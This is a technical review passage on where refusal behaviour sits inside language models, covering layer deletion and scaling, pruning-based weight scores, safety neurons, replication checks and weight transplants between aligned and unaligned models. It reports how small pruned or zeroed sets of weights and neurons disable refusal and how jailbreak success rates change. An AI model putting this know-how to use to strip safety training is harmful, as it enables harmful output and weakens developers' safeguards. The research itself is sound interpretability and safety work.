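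A comparison in the same study also makes it less likely that the critical layers detect harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues edited 50 jailbreak prompts, a few words at a time, into plain harmful requests and harmless ones. Activations for all three kinds of prompt were similar in layers 0 to 10, and harmless prompts separated from the others only from layer 11. Layers 4 to 6 may still detect harm, because similarity measures can miss a weak signal, as the results with trained classifiers showed. But the result fits equally well with early layers processing the meaning of words and later layers using it to detect harm.

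One control would be to compare deletions that worsen a model's predictions of ordinary text by the same amount. Suppose that deleting layers 4 to 6 raises the prediction error from 2.5 to 3.0, and so does deleting layers 20 to 26. If the first deletion cuts refusals from 98% to 30% and the second cuts them only to 95%, the early layers are specifically connected to refusal. If both cut refusals to 30%, general damage is enough to explain the drop.

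A second control would be to ask the shortened model what the request is about and whether it could cause harm. A model that answers correctly but no longer refuses has probably lost a connection between recognising harm and refusing. If it can't identify the topic, the deleted layers contribute to understanding text in general. Zhao and colleagues measured helpfulness for models they had edited, but not for models with layers deleted, so their results don't show which of these happened.

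### Multiplying the weights of a band

Shen Li and colleagues avoid the gap by keeping every layer and changing how strongly a band of layers acts. Starting with the rough band from the cosine comparison, they multiply all its weights by a constant α and count how many of 731 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts the model refuses. Harmless prompts suit this purpose because an aligned model already refuses most plainly harmful ones, so refusals of harmful prompts have little room to increase.

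The procedure then widens the band one layer at a time. With α above 1, Shen Li and colleagues keep the upper limit that gives the most refusals. With α below 1, which should weaken safety, they keep the upper limit that gives the fewest. They adjust the lower limit the same way.

Multiplying weights by 1.2 has more than a 20% effect, because the scaling factors of several matrices multiply together. In a Llama model, the MLP multiplies the results of two weight matrices together and passes the product through a third, so scaling all three makes its output roughly 1.2³, or about 1.7, times as large. The content that an attention head copies passes through two matrices and becomes 1.2², or 1.44, times as large. The scores that determine which tokens the head attends to also grow 1.44-fold, so the head concentrates on fewer tokens. These changes compound from layer to layer and affect everything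 the band does.

In Llama 3 8B, scaling layers 7 to 12 by 1.2 reduced the number of malicious prompts the model answered from 29 to 9. The main measure counts only refusals of harmless prompts, but this result shows that scaling a middle band of layers can also make the model refuse more harmful requests.

The search looks for the band of layers that produces the most refusals of harmless prompts. This doesn't show that the band distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, although *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* describes the layers as crucial for doing so. A model that distinguished them better would refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. If both kinds of refusal rise together, the simplest explanation is a stronger general tendency to refuse, perhaps in response to dangerous words.

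In Llama 2 7B, the final range is layers 6 to 14. It shares only layer 6 with the critical layers that Zhao and colleagues found by deleting layers.

### Does an irrelevant layer dilute safety?

The search assumes that, as the band widens, scaling another safety-related layer increases refusals, while scaling an unrelated layer "dilutes" the safety-related weights and makes refusals less frequent. The number of refusals would then peak when the band ends exactly where the safety layers do.

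A plausible explanation is that most models rescale the residual stream before using it, so a signal's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. Suppose layers A and B each add 2 units towards refusal, layers C and D above them each add 4 units of unrelated content, and the rest of the model adds another 10 unrelated units. The ratio of refusal to other content is 4/18, or 0.22. Multiplying the outputs of A and B by 1.5 raises it to 6/18, or 0.33. Scaling C as well lowers it to 6/20, or 0.30, and adding D lowers it to 6/22, or 0.27. The ratio therefore peaks when the scaled range ends at B, the last safety-related layer.

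The example works because C and D only add unrelated content. A real layer also reads what earlier layers wrote, and several other things could happen when the band reaches it:

- Layer C may turn the refusal signal into words such as "I cannot". Scaling it would increase refusals, so the band would include a layer that plays no part in recognising harm.
- Layer C may push towards answering harmless requests. Scaling it would reduce refusals, so the search would exclude a layer that does affect the decision.
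- Scaling C may make the text incoherent. The number of refusals would fall for a reason unrelated to safety.
- Layer D may contribute to refusal even if C doesn't. The number would fall at C and rise again at D, giving two peaks.

A peak therefore shows where scaling one more layer starts to reduce the number of refusals, whatever the reason. Treating the peak as the boundary of the safety layers also requires assuming that these layers are contiguous and that the layers above them only dilute their effect. If both assumptions were true, different sets of harmless prompts should give similar peaks.

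### The failed replication

Zongmin Li and colleagues tried to reproduce the scaling results on the same four models. The cosine comparison had worked with all their sets of harmful prompts, so they kept the lower limit at its initial position and searched for the upper one. They used the original values of α.

The code for deciding whether an answer was a refusal wasn't available, so they wrote two scoring methods. One searches for each model's typical refusal phrases, including those listed in the original study and others they found. The other has GPT-4 Turbo label each answer as a refusal, an attempt to follow the instruction, or unclear.

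Neither method reproduced the original number of refusals for the unscaled Llama 2. For Llama 3, the numbers in the search for the upper limit differed in magnitude from the published ones. For Phi-3, α is 0.8 and the limit should be at the layer with the fewest refusals. That layer appeared to be the model's last rather than layer 15.

Poor scoring is an unlikely explanation. One of the researchers labelled answers to 100 of the prompts for each model, and they compared these labels with the two methods using Cohen's kappa,

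κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.88 and 0.98 for GPT-4 and between 0.70 and 0.93 for the phrase search. These checks used only unscaled models, however. Scaled models may write stranger answers, which are harder to classify. The original team may also have counted refusals by a rule that neither method matches, which could explain the different totals but wouldn't by itself make the peaks depend on the prompts.

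Zongmin Li and colleagues tested that dependence by drawing two more sets of 731 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Each set covers ten categories of refusal equally. They scored all three sets with GPT-4. The table compares their results with the ranges in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*.

| Model | Original range | Relative depth | Upper limit in the replication |
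|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 6–14 of 32 | 0.19–0.44 | peaks at 16, 20, 24 and 29 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6–12 of 32 | 0.19–0.38 | peaks at 13, 16 and 28 |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 of 18 | 0.33–0.61 | curve too smooth to give a limit on the original prompts |
| Phi-3 mini | 11–15 of 32 | 0.34–0.47 | no minimum on either new set |

The peaks for Llama 2 range from the middle of the model to a relative depth of 0.91. Llama 2 has several peaks on both new sets, which contradicts the assumption of a single contiguous band. One of the Llama 3 peaks is only one layer above the original limit, which would be negligible on its own, but the others are at layers 16 and 28.

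The peak would move somewhat by chance. If a model refuses 30% of 731 prompts, a new sample of the same size from the same source would typically change the number of refusals by about 12. Neighbouring bands are tested on the same prompts, so the comparison between them is less noisy, but a low peak could still easily move by a layer or two. Chance could move it from layer 13 to layer 28 only if the curve were very flat.

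The topics of the prompts may matter as well. If models refuse questions about, say, privacy and violence through partly different layers, measurements on a set with a different mix of topics would peak at different layers. That would explain the result even if the original measurements were correct, but the 731 original prompts still couldn't determine one band of layers for refusal in general.

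Zongmin Li and colleagues mark the ranges as impossible to identify for all four models, so they couldn't calculate an overlap between sets, though they did for the other methods they tested. They describe their findings as a diagnosis of inconsistency rather than a rejection of the methods' practical benefits. They tested only the upper limit and one value of α per model. Their results don't undermine the rough location from the cosine comparison, but remove most of the support for limits as exact as "layers 6 to 14".

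### Editing a layer to make the model safer

Researchers also train selected layers to make the model refuse more often, and treat the layers where this works best as evidence of where the safety behaviour is located. After their deletion experiments, Zhao and colleagues edited Mistral 7B by changing the weights of chosen layers until the activations at layers 29, 30 and 31 all led to a safe answer when converted into tokens with the logit lens.

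The table gives the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak after each edit, along with the score on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of ordinary answers out of 10.

| Edited layers | Jailbreaks that succeed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24% | 6.78 |

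Editing layer 13 works almost as well as editing layer 4, with less loss of quality, even though layer 13 is not one of the critical layers. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless regard the single-layer edits as confirmation that early layers are crucial. Wang and Veitch want researchers to check whether an edit elsewhere works equally well, and the layer 13 edit comes close.

Layer 26 may have done poorly for a reason unrelated to refusal, which is that an edit so late in the model has too few layers left to act through. It can influence only two more layers before the first target, layer 29, whereas an edit at layer 4 can influence 24.

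The training method matters as well as the choice of layers. Zhao and colleagues also trained only the critical layers of Mistral with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. This gave significant protection against only one of the jailbreaks, GPTFuzzer. They suggest that their own edit works better because it trains several layers near the output towards a safe answer, while LoRA training uses only the final output.

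They call the target layers "toxic", because these layers tend to favour the first token of a harmful answer. A layer's toxic score is

toxic score = value of the harmful token / value of the most likely token

and layers that average above 0.5 become targets. In their example, a layer gives 0.6 to "Sorry" and 0.4 to "Sure", so its score is 0.67 and it becomes a target, even though it favours the refusal. The printed algorithm uses another rule, which targets a layer only if the best refusal token has less than half the value of the most likely token. The same layer would score 1 and escape. Either rule will tend to pick out layers near the top when a model complies, because that is where the logit lens starts to show what the model is about to write. A high toxic score is weak evidence that harmful knowledge is stored there.

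DINM, a method from *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024), edits the "toxic layer". According to *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025), this is the layer where safe and unsafe responses to an adversarial prompt differ most. DINM trains that layer so that the model gives the safe response, while trying to preserve the model's general knowledge. Some older editing methods choose which region to edit by tracing the subject of a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower in a sentence about its location. They don't transfer easily to detoxification, because an adversarial prompt often has no clear subject.

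In Mistral 7B v0.1, DINM selects layer 32, the last one when counting from 1, as the toxic layer. Editing it gave safe responses in 96.55% of cases on average, compared with 77.57% for layer 31, 76.73% for layer 15 and 67.88% for layer 1. The researchers conclude that edits work better the closer they are to the toxic layer, but the improvement is abrupt. Moving from layer 15 to layer 31 gains less than one percentage point, and moving from layer 31 to layer 32 gains about 19.

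The selection rule also favours late layers if it measures the difference as a distance. Activation vectors grow longer with depth, and doubling the lengths of two vectors doubles the distance between them if the angle stays the same. The last layer could therefore have the largest difference even if an earlier layer had first separated the two responses.

Zhao and colleagues found that editing layer 26 of Mistral did little, while DINM worked best when it edited the last layer of an early version of the same model. The two studies used different training objectives and tested different attacks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But editing the last layer has an advantage, because the model converts that layer's output straight into token probabilities. Training it can replace a harmful answer with a safe one without changing how any earlier layer processes the request.

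## Scoring individual weights and neurons

Researchers can also work at a finer scale than changing whole layers by scoring each weight or neuron on how much refusal depends on it, then finding where the highest scores are. Several of these scores come from research on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights it doesn't need.

### Two scores borrowed from pruning

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, estimate how much a network's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, would change without a given weight. They multiply each weight w by a switch c, which is 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is absent. Testing every switch would take a separate pass over the data for each weight. Instead, they calculate how fast the loss changes as the switch begins to move away from 1, and one forward and one backward pass give this rate for all the weights at once. It equals the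 weight times the gradient of the loss L:

SNIP score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied the score to refusal in Llama 2 7B and 13B chat. The loss is −log P(refusal), where P(refusal) is the probability the model assigns to a refusal after a harmful request. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make refusal less likely. If the gradient is +0.2, deleting the weight should make refusal more likely, but the score is still 0.1, so a weight that works against refusal can also score high. The estimate also applies to one small change at a time, so it may miss two weights that can each make up for the other's deletion.

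Wei and colleagues also used Wanda, which is simpler:

Wanda score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here x is the list of values that the weight multiplies as the model processes the refusals, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score measures how much removing the weight would change the output of its own matrix. It doesn't account for what later layers do with that output, and it relates to refusal only because the text used to compute it consists of refusals.

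### Why researchers subtract ordinary tasks

To refuse a request for steps to commit fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal and write a coherent reply. Many of the weights that score highly on refusals will therefore be ones the model needs for any text.

Wei and colleagues confirmed this by removing only the highest-scoring weights from Llama 2 7B chat. The model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six tests of reading, reasoning and science fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Three of these tests offer two answers and three offer four, so guessing would average about 0.38. Wei and colleagues count any response without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it is nonsense.

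They therefore score the weights a second time on ordinary instructions and subtract one set from the other:

safety-critical weights = top q% on refusals, minus top p% on ordinary instructions

In a search over many values of p and q, removing less than 3% of the weights was enough to let nearly all harmful requests through while accuracy stayed above 0.5. A weight matrix can also be split into a sum of simple components, called ranks, each of whose output lies along a single direction. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix, or about 2.5%, was also enough.

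A model whose accuracy drops from 0.58 to 0.50 has lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing, so an accuracy of 0.5 is weaker evidence than it seems that the model kept its ordinary ability. The results for ranks are better evidence that a model can lose its safety behaviour while keeping that ability. At one setting, accuracy stayed at 0.58 while the model stopped refusing 71% of plain harmful requests. Both results come from one family of models and one collection of harmful prompts.

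The study also compared these scores with probes. Probes on more than half of the attention heads in Llama 2 7B chat distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the best probes weakened refusal less than removing the weights left after subtraction, when both reduced the model's accuracy by the same amount.

### Testing whole rows and columns

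Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, score larger units. They use "neuron" for a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in the attention part, so their neurons are not just the intermediate MLP values that most researchers mean by the word. For a neuron N and a harmful request x, the score is

importance = ‖h without N − h‖

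where h is the output of the neuron's layer for x. A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a threshold for every request in the set. For an MLP neuron, the difference is simply its activation times its output weights, so the researchers can compute all the neurons together. For the matrices that decide which tokens a head attends to, they approximate it by the change in the attention weights.

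Like Wanda, this score doesn't measure refusal specifically, so a neuron that matters for all text could still be selected. Setting the selected neurons to zero provides stronger evidence.

| Model | Attack success: before | Without safety neurons | Without random neurons | Accuracy: before | Without safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.2% | 87.2% | 6.0% | 36.5% | 34.8% |
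| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 19.0% | 82.8% | 21.9% | 70.6% | 67.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 36.7% | 86.5% | 38.6% | 51.4% | 50.3% |

Accuracy here is the average score on a general-knowledge test and a set of maths problems. A model that wrote nonsense would fail the maths problems, so general damage can't explain the loss of refusal. The neurons make up less than 1% of the parameters, and removing between 0.2% and 0.5% was enough to break safety in each model.

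Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report the split of safety neurons between attention and the MLP for only one model, Llama 2 7B chat, where 77% are in attention and 23% are in the MLP. Attention supplies only about 36% of the rows and columns that the test covers, so it has about twice its proportional share of safety neurons. They explain this by arguing that recognising a threat depends mainly on understanding the request, which they attribute to attention, and requires little stored knowledge.

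*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether safety neurons are in attention or the MLP, and cites Chen and colleagues for the view that they are in the MLP. But Chen and colleagues scored only MLP neurons, so their results can't be used to compare the two. *From Detection to Refusal* gives a structural reason to expect attention to be involved. MLP neurons can't compare tokens, so they can only transform a signal already present at a token's position. That signal could still be a single dangerous word at that position.

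Wei and colleagues' results instead suggest that the weights specific to safety are more concentrated in the MLP. In Llama 2 7B chat, the top weights for refusals and for ordinary instructions overlap less in the MLP than in attention. Every matrix contributes the same share of its weights before the overlap is removed, so a larger share must remain in the MLP afterwards. Attention may contain many components that matter for harmful requests, but they are harder to separate from those that matter for other requests.

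The claim that safety neurons work in "the first several layers" comes from removing them cumulatively. When removal started from the bottom layer, safety had almost completely broken down after the first 10 of 32 layers in Llama 2 and Mistral, and after the first 16 in Llama 3. When it started from the top, safety broke down only when nearly all the safety neurons were gone. This difference is good evidence that refusal depends on the safety neurons in the lower layers. But 16 layers is half of Llama 3, and the experiment doesn't show how many safety neurons each layer has.

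Damage in a low layer also spreads through all the layers above it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared the safety neurons with an equal number of random neurons, but they don't mention matching them by layer. Chen and colleagues did match by layer in their own experiment, drawing as many random neurons from each layer as there were safety neurons in it.

### The same scores on ten sets of prompts

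If these methods find a fixed part of the model, different sets of harmful prompts should lead to the same weights. Zongmin Li and colleagues, who could not reproduce the layer-scaling results, also tested this for weights and neurons. They ran each method on the original prompts and on nine new sets of the same size, each covering several kinds of harm. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of weights identified with all ten sets divided by the number identified with at least one.

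The fourth scoring method, NLSR, trains small LoRA matrices to make a model safer and keeps the largest 20% of their entries. The table gives the range across models, before and after subtracting the region for ordinary instructions.

| Method | Models | IoU | IoU after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | four | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | four | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neuron test | four | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
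| NLSR | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR | Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

An IoU is hard to judge without knowing what chance would produce. If k random sets each hold a share q of the weights, a given weight is in all of them with probability qᵏ and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. The expected IoU is therefore about

qᵏ / (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)

If ten sets each held 9% of the weights, the largest share tested for SNIP and Wanda, and were chosen at random, their expected overlap would be about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. For NLSR's 20%, it would be about 10⁻⁷, so even the overlap of 0.01 in Mistral is nearly 90,000 times what we would expect by chance.

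Random sets are a weak baseline, however. A large weight that multiplies large values will score high on almost any text, so ten sets of cookery questions would also produce overlapping regions. This effect is clearest in Wanda, where only the size of a weight's inputs can change between datasets. That probably explains why Wanda's regions overlap more than SNIP's, and its higher IoU is not evidence that it identifies safety-related weights more reliably.

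An IoU for ten sets also understates how well any two of them agree, because a weight counts as shared only if it is in all ten. With SNIP at 1% in Llama 2 7B chat, the IoU is 0.29. The weights common to all ten regions could make up anywhere from 31% of each region, if every other weight were missing from just one region, to 80%, if each region's other weights appeared in no other region. So an IoU of 0.29 rules out a single exact region, but not a sizeable common core.

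### What the common core consists of

The IoU falls after subtraction because the core, the weights on which the datasets agree, has a larger share of ordinary-task weights than the ten regions combined. Subtraction removes the same ordinary-task weights from all ten regions. If these make up a share a of the core and a share b of the weights found in at least one region, the IoU changes by a factor of (1 − a)/(1 − b), which is less than 1 only if a is larger than b.

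Much of the agreement between datasets comes from neurons and weights that are not specific to safety. In the neuron test on Llama 2 7B chat, subtracting the region for ordinary instructions lowers the IoU from 0.62 to 0.16, so at least 74% of the neurons in the common core also belong to that region. For SNIP in the same model, subtracting the top 2% of ordinary-task weights from the top 1% of safety weights lowers the IoU from 0.29 to 0.18, so at least 38% of the shared safety weights are also ordinary-task weights.

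Other studies also find that safety overlaps with a model's other abilities. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran their test on Wikipedia text to find what they call foundation neurons. They report that too few safety neurons lie outside this group to keep a model fully safe through later training. Chen and colleagues scored neurons by how much their activations changed when training made a model more harmless, and again when training made it more helpful. In Llama 2 7B, the two rankings shared about 15,000 of their top 20,000 neurons, compared with about 1,100 expected by chance.

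Yet removing the safety neurons lowered the accuracy of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' models by only one to three points. A neuron can evidently score high on ordinary text even if removing it does little harm there, perhaps because other neurons can take over. Subtraction may therefore discard some neurons that refusal depends on.

### Stable within one source of prompts

Where the prompts come from matters more than how many there are. In Llama 3 8B, the number of safety neurons fell from 8,912 with 10 harmful requests to 2,329 with 200, then hardly changed, reaching 2,314 with 800. All the requests came from one collection, so the stable count doesn't show that requests from another source would give a similar one.

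Zongmin Li and colleagues tested the same model with sets from two sources. Their nine new sets came from one collection and were almost identical in average meaning, while the original set came from another. They added the sets one by one. The last set added lowered the IoU after subtraction by only 3.3% when it was one of the nine, but by 23.7% when it was the original. With only two sources, we can't tell how much further a third would lower it.

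They then built sets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, sets with more similar topics tended to give more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. These correlations come from just ten pairs of topics, and those for SNIP in Llama 2 7B chat are not statistically significant. For the neuron test, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

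Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran their test in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and found that two languages typically shared less than 30% of their safety neurons. They conclude that each language has its own safety mechanism. But their score measures any effect on a layer's output, so it may simply pick out neurons that process the language of the request.

By contrast, changing the random seed used in training makes little difference. Chen and colleagues trained five copies of each model on the same data with different seeds, and the sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

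Zongmin Li and colleagues computed these scores using mostly English datasets and models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that IoU is a narrow measure of consistency. They did not test whether the regions serve the same function even when their weights differ. They consider several explanations, including that safety depends on different weights for different inputs, that other neurons compensate for those that researchers constrain, and that a safety region exists but has no precise boundary.

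### Different weights, same layers?

Two sets of weights can come from the same layers without sharing any weights. If one set of prompts selects a thousand weights in layer 12 and another selects a different thousand there, the IoU is 0 even though both sets are in the same layer. The low overlaps are therefore a problem for anyone who wants to protect particular weights, but much less of a problem for a claim about layers. Testing such a claim would mean comparing the number of selected weights in each layer across datasets, but Zongmin Li and colleagues do not report these counts.

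The number of weights or neurons selected in each layer would mean little for several methods, because the selection rule largely fixes it. Wei and colleagues take the top q% of every row of every matrix, so all layers have the same share selected until the subtraction step. The released code for the neuron test takes the top 1,000 or 2,000 neurons in each matrix, then keeps those that recur for every request. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) selects the same number of neurons in every layer, then drops those that are also active on harmless inputs. *NeST* (2026) trains a probe at each layer and keeps neurons whose probe weights are unusually large for that layer, which hides any difference in overall strength between layers.

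Scores that compare neurons across the whole model can have the opposite problem. At least eight of the ten top neurons that Chen and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B are in layers 26 to 30, at a relative depth of 0.81 to 0.94. Their score is the size of a change in activation, so if activations are larger in late layers, as they are in the residual stream, the same proportional change will score higher there. The list also covers only ten of 20,000 neurons, so it is weak evidence of where the rest are.

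Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, do publish a count for every layer. They record each MLP neuron's activation at the last token for 200 harmful prompts, 200 harmless ones and 200 questions from a general-knowledge test. They keep neurons that are significantly more active on harmful prompts, then compute

ρ = (average on knowledge questions − average on harmless prompts) / (average on harmful prompts − average on harmless prompts)

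A value near 1 means that the knowledge questions activate the neuron as much as harmful prompts do, and any neuron above 0.5 is discarded. The rest are ranked by AUROC across the whole model, so neither the number of neurons per layer nor the size of the activations biases the result.

Almost none of the top 2,500 neurons are in the early layers. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the number of these neurons per layer rises steeply around layers 8 to 14 and peaks at layers 12 to 16, a relative depth of 0.38 to 0.50. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, most are in layers 15 to 21, a relative depth of 0.54 to 0.75.

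This is the most informative count by layer, but it measures where single neurons distinguish harmful prompts at the last token, so it is closer to a probe than to a test of what refusal depends on. *Tripwire* also holds these neurons at the average activation they have on harmful prompts. Holding them there at all times cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43% to 0.8% in Llama 2 and from 33% to 0.3% in Llama 3.1. It also made the models refuse 15% and 31% of ordinary requests, respectively. The neurons can therefore cause refusal, but the experiment doesn't show that refusal fails without them.

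An earlier study by three of the four *Tripwire* researchers deleted runs of layers and placed the critical layers of Llama 2 7B at 4 to 6. Token position may explain part of the difference. Deleting a layer affects every token, including the dangerous words, and the test by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, which also points to low layers, measures changes across the whole request. *Tripwire* examines only the last token, which may hold little information about the request by layer 6.

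## Comparing and transplanting the weights of aligned and unaligned models

Most scores for weights and neurons are computed from the aligned model alone, so they can't distinguish what safety training added from what came from pretraining. Comparing the aligned model's weights with the base model's makes that distinction possible, and transplanting weights then tests which of the changes transfer refusal.

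### Measuring the change in each layer

For a weight matrix W, the change is

ΔW = W(aligned) − W(base)

The usual measure of the size of ΔW is its Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing ‖ΔW‖ by ‖W(base)‖ gives the relative change.

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) computes this ratio for every layer of several model families. Averaged over layers, it is 0.006 for Mistral v0.3, 0.045 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.110 to 0.156 for the Llama 3.2 models. The study attributes these differences partly to how much reinforcement learning the developers used. It also finds that Qwen models with under 1 billion parameters change three to four times as much as those with 3 billion or more. The Llama 3.2 models are small too, so their size may also contribute to their higher ratios. Post-training changed every matrix in Qwen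 2.5 7B, so researchers can't rule out any of its layers as unchanged.

MLP weights tend to change more than attention weights. Sun and colleagues found this on average across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B, although they were studying how models learn to follow instructions, not refusal. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) also reports larger norms for the MLP changes, but a norm grows with the number of weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, a layer's MLP has about 4.2 times as many weights as its attention part, so the norm of its change would be about twice as large even if every weight changed by the same amount.

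### Why a large change may not affect refusal

A matrix acts on an activation x, so training changes its output by ΔW x. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far x lies along a direction v, multiplies the result by a strength σ, and adds it to the output along another direction u. Suppose that training added one term with strength 10 to layer A and one term with strength 1 to layer B. If harmful requests average 0.01 along v in layer A and 3 along v in layer B, the output changes by 0.1 in layer A and by 3 in layer B. Layer A's weights changed ten times as much as layer B's, but its output changed only a thirtieth as much. Even a large change in output may not affect refusal, because later layers may not use it or may use it for tone or formatting.

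Summary measures of a weight matrix can also be uninformative. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) examines effective rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix makes substantial use of. It finds that effective rank barely responds to updates of the size made in post-training, whatever they do to the model. Post-training changes it by only 0.13% in Qwen3 0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3 8B. Earlier researchers took such small changes as evidence that post-training is superficial, but random updates also changed effective rank by at most 0.5% in all seven pairs of models tested. Comparisons between layers therefore also need a random baseline.

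### Looking for directions specific to safety

If alignment changes weights along directions that serve only safety, a defence could protect those directions and leave the rest free for further training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They decomposed the weight difference between each aligned model and its base, and kept the strongest directions. They then trained the aligned model further, either on maths problems or on harmful answers. From the resulting weight change, they kept only the part that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, that part should preserve much of the effect of the harmful training and little of the effect of the maths training.

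The control used the same number of directions, picked at random from the same decomposition. The table shows the paper's scores with a quarter of the directions, converted into shares of the full effect of training. At 0%, the model scores the same as before the extra training, and at 100% it scores the same as after unrestricted training.

| Model | Maths: strongest directions | Maths: random directions | Harm: strongest directions | Harm: random directions |
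|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest alignment directions make any kind of training more effective, and so are not specific to safety. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the three larger models, the strongest directions have a clearer advantage over random ones for harm than for maths. The maths figures for these models are rough, because the underlying scores rose by only 0.07 to 0.11 and were published to two decimal places. Even so, the alignment directions could matter more for safety than for maths in larger models.

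Another test compares the main directions of two weight changes. If the columns of Q and R are the main directions of each, at right angles to one another and of length one, the overlap is

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are entirely at right angles and 1 if the smaller set lies within the space of the larger. Harmful training undoes alignment, so Ponkshe and colleagues expected the changes made by alignment and by harmful training to overlap the most if a safety subspace existed. That pair did not overlap the most in any layer of any of the five models, and harmful training overlapped most with maths training.

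One reason may be that the harmful and maths training both started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, whereas the alignment change came from the developer's much longer training. A shared starting point doesn't explain everything, because in models that Ponkshe and colleagues had themselves tuned for safety, the maths change overlapped most with the safety change. Harmful training may also stop a model from refusing without reversing the weight changes that made it refuse.

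They also restricted the training changes in one layer at a time, for ten layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and safety did not separate from general learning in any of them. This is their most direct evidence about depth, but it comes from a model that also showed no separation when they restricted all layers together. Even if no direction is specific to safety, refusal could still depend mostly on changes in a few layers, along directions that also serve other purposes.

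Ponkshe and colleagues report similar overlaps at every layer between the activations for harmful prompts and for maths problems. This is compatible with the success of probes, because two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still have different averages, and a probe needs only that difference.

### Transplanting weights into an unaligned model

To test the effect of weight changes directly, Zong and colleagues counted how many refusals came with each transplant. They used two pairs of models:

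- In the Qwen pair, with 28 layers, the unaligned model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The aligned one is RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after safety training on about 15,000 examples.
- In the Llama pair, with 32 layers, the unaligned model is Llama 3.1 8B. The aligned one is saferlhf_ultra_sft, which its developer made by fine-tuning the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B on safety data.

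The Qwen pair isolates safety training fairly well, but the Llama pair does not, because its models also differ in everything that Meta's post-training changed.

Zong and colleagues kept 30 harmful prompts from each of three collections (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench), all of which the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered. They later repeated the main tests for the Qwen pair on 100 new prompts chosen the same way. The table gives the number of refusals after each transplant, with the three 30-prompt sets in the order above. The first five rows cover both attention and MLP weights.

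| Transplanted weights | Qwen pair, three sets of 30 | Qwen pair, set of 100 | Llama pair, three sets of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 8 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First half | 8, 11, 10 | 24 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half | 9, 11, 18 | 44 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Attention, all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 8 | 5, 0, 0 |
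| MLP, all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 61 | 21, 4, 17 |

### MLP weights and attention weights

In every comparison, transplanting MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting attention weights. In the larger test, MLP weights restored 61 refusals and attention weights restored 8. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues, who transplanted weights in the opposite direction and found that a chat model stayed safe with the base model's attention weights.

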